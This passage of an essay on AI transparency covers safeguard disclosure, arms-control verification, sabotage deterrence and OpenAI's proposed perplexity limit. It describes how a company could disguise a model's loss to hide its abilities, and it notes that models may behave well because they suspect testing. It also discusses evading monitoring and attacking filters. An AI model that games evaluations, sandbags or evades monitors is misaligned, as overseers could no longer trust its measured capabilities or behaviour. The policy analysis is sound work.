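This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%. The announcement therefore leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off. Announcing made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and picture set, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, announcing made no difference on one picture set and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on the other.

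Fenaux and colleagues see this as a sign of a wider conflict between transparency and security, since revealing even one small fact hurt the defender. But the harm is tiny, because a sensible attacker already expects a defence. In the ImageNet example, the attacker's best strategy is to assume there is one about 95% of the time. The defender also benefits from silence only because it sometimes leaves its model undefended, and an AI company could hardly justify switching off its bioweapons filter one day in five to keep attackers uncertain.

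The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company can tell the public it has a safeguard at very little risk. It is weaker evidence about the risk of publishing how the safeguard works, which could be far greater. For the attack that gained most, practising on the right kind of model raised the damage to defended classifiers from 3.4 to 17.2 percentage points. A detailed description of a filter might give attackers a similar advantage, but an experiment with images can't show how large that advantage would be against a chatbot.

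A general description gives the public most of what it can use, and only testers need the details. It might say that the company screens requests for help with biological weapons and that outside testers have tried to get past the screen. Fenaux and colleagues also suggest that a developer could use several defences without saying which one is active. Delaying publication of a safeguard's details is useful if the company has since replaced that safeguard, but much less so if the new one shares its weaknesses.

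### Why computer security favours openness

Computer security experts have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a good military code should stay secure even if the enemy stole its design. Hall and colleagues think AI developers can learn from this tradition.

Critics of relying on secrecy admit that hiding a well-built system may make attacks harder. But they argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and that a company that thinks its design is hidden may look for flaws less carefully. Openness brings in more people to find flaws and lets other companies avoid the same mistakes. For example, the American standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions in which anyone can try to break the candidates.

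This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Fenaux and colleagues, who measured a single contest between an attacker and a fixed set of defences. Hall and colleagues are interested in what happens over years, when the defender can learn from attacks and improve, so openness that makes early attacks easier can also make later ones harder.

How much published detail helps attackers depends on how quickly someone can repair the flaw it reveals. Suppose attackers would find a flaw on their own in week 10, and the company would repair it in week 52 if nobody reported it. Attackers could exploit it for 42 weeks. If a researcher published the flaw immediately and the company repaired it in four weeks, attackers would have only those four weeks. If the researcher told only the company and the repair still took four weeks, attackers would have no time to exploit it. But if no repair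 existed, publication would give attackers the flaw ten weeks early.

Security researchers usually warn privately first and then publish. Hall and colleagues support this kind of graded disclosure and don't ask companies to reveal every detail, so their position is closer to tiered disclosure than their title suggests.

Repair is often harder in AI, as Shevlane and Dafoe expected. Someone who loses the key to an encrypted system can change the key and keep the design, but a filter trained to recognise dangerous requests has no separate key to change. The developer has to retrain it, and the new version may have similar gaps. Researchers have worked on the weakness in image classifiers for over a decade, yet the defended classifier in the ImageNet example still had an error rate of 36% under attack, compared with an average of 28% when not attacked. Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher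 Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for this reason. People who study dangerous germs share less than software researchers do, because the human body can't be patched the way software can.

Even in ordinary software, the case for prompt publication now depends more on how quickly users get fixes. Researchers commonly give a company up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the assumptions behind this practice no longer hold, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anthropic has found that AI models can turn published software fixes into working attacks, so anyone slow to install a fix is in more danger than before. This is a reason to distribute fixes faster and to publish details only after most users have them, but a poor reason to keep flaws secret altogether,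 since attackers can also use AI to look for unpublished ones.

### Security measures

The public has a strong interest in knowing whether a company could stop someone from stealing its model weights, but hardly anyone needs to know the layout of its network. A company can say what sort of attacker it has prepared for, when outsiders last tested its defences, and whether it has fixed the serious weaknesses they found. This information helps customers and legislators while giving little away to a capable spy.

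There is a stronger case for withholding details about particular systems, alarm settings and staff, because an attacker could use them directly. The company can still apply Kerckhoffs's rule in private by checking whether its defences would fail if someone read the plan. If they would, it needs better defences as well as a secret plan. After fixing a weakness, the company can usually publish what went wrong, provided it has checked for the same weakness elsewhere.

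Toner adds that officials should compare the risk of disclosure with the risk that already exists. Attackers have already reached sensitive information stored inside the companies. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Sending a secret to a well-protected government system may add little to that risk, whereas posting it on a public website removes any protection it had.

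Hall and colleagues note that software companies often hire outside experts to examine their security and promise in advance to publish the report. An AI developer could do the same for the security of its model weights, leaving exploitable details out of the public version. Because it would have promised to publish before anyone knew the result, it could not quietly withhold a bad report.

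## Whether visible training runs restrain competitors or spur them

Published information can change how fast companies race even if it contains nothing a competitor could copy, because companies decide how long to spend on safety partly by guessing how close their competitors are. Suppose a company needs six months to finish its tests and thinks its nearest competitor is equally likely to be two or ten months behind. Losing the lead would cost it $10 billion, so testing has an expected cost of $5 billion. If the company expects an untested model to cost it $4 billion in accidents and lawsuits, it skips the tests. If the competitor published its progress, the company would run the tests when the gap was ten months.

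But if an untested model would cost the company $6 billion, it runs the tests while it doesn't know how far behind its competitor is. It would skip them if it learned that the gap was only two months. Disclosure can therefore slow a race or speed it up, depending on how much an untested model would cost the company.

### Why arms control is rare

Countries face a harsher version of this problem with weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why two rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though both would save money. A country can let inspectors in to ease fears of secret cheating, but inspectors who can find a hidden weapon may also learn how strong the country's other forces are and how to attack them.

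For an agreement to work, inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating but reveal so little else that the inspecting country would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, the two sides could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspections reveal much more, there may be no level of openness that both sides can accept.

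A simplified example shows how this happens. Let p be the chance that inspectors detect cheating. Country B would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught, so it keeps the agreement only if

60(1 − p) ≤ 40p, which means p ≥ 0.6

Country A gets 50 from the agreement. Attacking B would be worth 20 to A without inspections, and 20 + 60p with them. A keeps the agreement only if

20 + 60p ≤ 50, which means p ≤ 0.5

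B cheats if p is below 0.6 and A attacks if p is above 0.5, so no level of inspection works. The agreement could work if A's satellites could detect cheating 60% of the time, because A wouldn't need inspectors. It could also work if B moved its other secrets away from the inspected sites, so that an attack was worth only 20 + 20p. Any p of at least 0.6 would then be enough.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the Americans, who invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves,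 so the cases can't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, but they involve very different weapons and governments.

### How training runs differ from weapons sites

Large data centres are hard to hide, but nobody can tell from the building what the chips are computing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors would have to see so much to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. It finds a ban on developing superintelligence more promising, because countries could keep the clusters capable of training it separate from the chips that run their military AI, much as B moved its secrets in the example.

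*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion about inspecting chips: if engineers develop a secure way to inspect them without exposing the user's private information, the remaining secrecy problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

Both ideas work best if training compute is a good guide to how dangerous a model is, and it has become less reliable. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic revealed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish warned that a threshold at that level, which SB 53 uses, could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

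An inspector who also wanted to judge a developer's algorithms would have to read its code, which is what competitors most want to see. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can check whether a reactor is producing material for bombs without learning how to design a better reactor.

Published training summaries, by contrast, reveal little that would help an attacker. But each developer writes its own, so a rival government would have almost no chance of catching a false one (in the example, p would be close to zero).

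### Threatening to disable a project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a kind of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. If one country seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disable the project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, at worst, physical attacks. No country would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

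For the threat to work, a country has to recognise a dangerous project early enough to stop it. SB 53's transparency reports come too late, because developers publish them when they deploy a model, and by then they may have copied the weights to many places. The notice that Belfield wants companies to give governments before training would come early enough, but it would include the location of the computing cluster, which a saboteur would also want to know.

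Better information could prevent some mistaken attacks. Suppose 5% of very large training runs are bids for dominance, and that warning signs, such as a sudden increase in computation, appear in 90% of those runs and 20% of ordinary ones. The chance that a run with warning signs is dangerous is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 19%

so about four in five attacks would hit an ordinary project. If published summaries explained most of the innocent signs, and only 2% of ordinary runs still looked alarming, the chance would rise to 70%. But a government with a dangerous project would publish a reassuring summary too. If its rivals knew this, they would ignore the honest summaries as well, unless inspectors had confirmed them.

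*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protected their projects very well against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. Many of the measures that RAND lists for protecting algorithmic secrets would also keep saboteurs out. A country would therefore find it hard to protect its AI projects from theft while leaving them easy to disable without a war.

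The threat is also vague until countries agree on what would trigger it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measurable threshold, but intended it as a limit companies would set on themselves rather than a trigger for sabotage.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct tokens in a test the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

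loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e^loss, so lower figures are better for both. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and a more recent model about 0.76. In other words, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to 47%.

That improvement may look small, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

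OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Pachocki admits that publishing the loss figures also helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

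### Anthropic's figures and objections

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve, going back to Claude 1. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

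| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

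A less obvious trick could also work. Suppose a company trained a model with a loss of 0.76 to give a one-in-a-million probability to tokens that make up 1% of the test. If its loss on those tokens had been average before, its total loss would become

0.76 + 0.01 × (13.8 − 0.76) ≈ 0.89

which is most of the way back to GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. Even then, the auditors might struggle to tell cheating from a legitimate change, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

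The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Models with more pretraining also seem to behave better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that some models are better at recognising tests, so part of the fall may come from models behaving well because they suspect they are being tested.

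These are good reasons not to use loss as the only limit, but weaker reasons to leave it out of a set of limits. Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple limit on perplexity would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development and companies could improve the rule later.

Their bigger worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal the discoveries, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended. Their proposal would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. But inspectors could enforce that only by seeing some of the companies' most valuable secrets, so this remedy faces Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

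Kaplan would rather track three things: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published some related numbers in September. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, and safety received 6% of the computation used for that work in one week of July. Anthropic dropped METR's check of this split, so the company is the only source for the 6% figure.

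### Whether competitors hurry

Anthropic published its curve less than two weeks after OpenAI, and Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". This is good evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another's, but the exchange has not yet produced a shared limit.

The curves also showed competitors how much progress the labs were making. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, and the November one is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Competitors have a reason to hurry now that they know that pretraining is producing gains again at OpenAI and that Anthropic is further ahead than its products suggest, but nobody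 has shown that any company has sped up as a result.

The clearest case of a company rushing to respond to a competitor followed a product launch. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and released a rival chatbot, Bard, within months. But ChatGPT directly threatened Google's search business, and a training run plotted on a chart may be less alarming.

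Governments may respond more to their perception of a rival's progress than to measurements of it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. Qian attributes this partly to the shock of DeepSeek's success and the fear that China has an advantage the benchmarks miss. People who fear this want a larger lead before accepting a slowdown, and more accurate figures may do little to change their minds.

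Visible progress also helps followers directly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. If this is right, a US slowdown could shrink the American lead less than many people expect, because Chinese developers would have less to follow. The estimate also includes gains from distillation and spying, so it doesn't show how much published research contributes.

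Companies can copy good practices as well as capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says competitors become more interested in a safety practice after job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too.

A visible slowdown could calm competitors only if they believed it was real. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so there probably was a delay. If companies registered their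 planned dates with a government before training, as Belfield suggests, officials could check how long a delay lasted.

Some prominent Chinese experts have declined to follow the American companies. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, favoured mandatory incident reporting, as in civil aviation. The United States and China agreed in September to notify each other of AI incidents but have not yet defined what counts as one.

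### The antitrust suit

American companies that try to slow down together may also break the law. On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking to represent other paying customers across the country. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

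The subscribers' main evidence is public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global slowdown. The subscribers object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

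Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting on safety work.

American antitrust law is generally stricter about agreements between competitors than about similar decisions they make separately. Publishing a loss curve is therefore probably safer than promising competitors not to go below a certain loss, and a promise that applies only if the others make it too is riskier still. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as a measure that companies could use "individually". But common limits would reassure competitors only if each company expected the others to keep them, and that expectation could make separate promises look like an agreement.

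A limit set by Congress would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private deal. Amodei has asked for federal legislation, including a rule requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Such a law would also need a way to check when each model finished training, which the public cannot now know.
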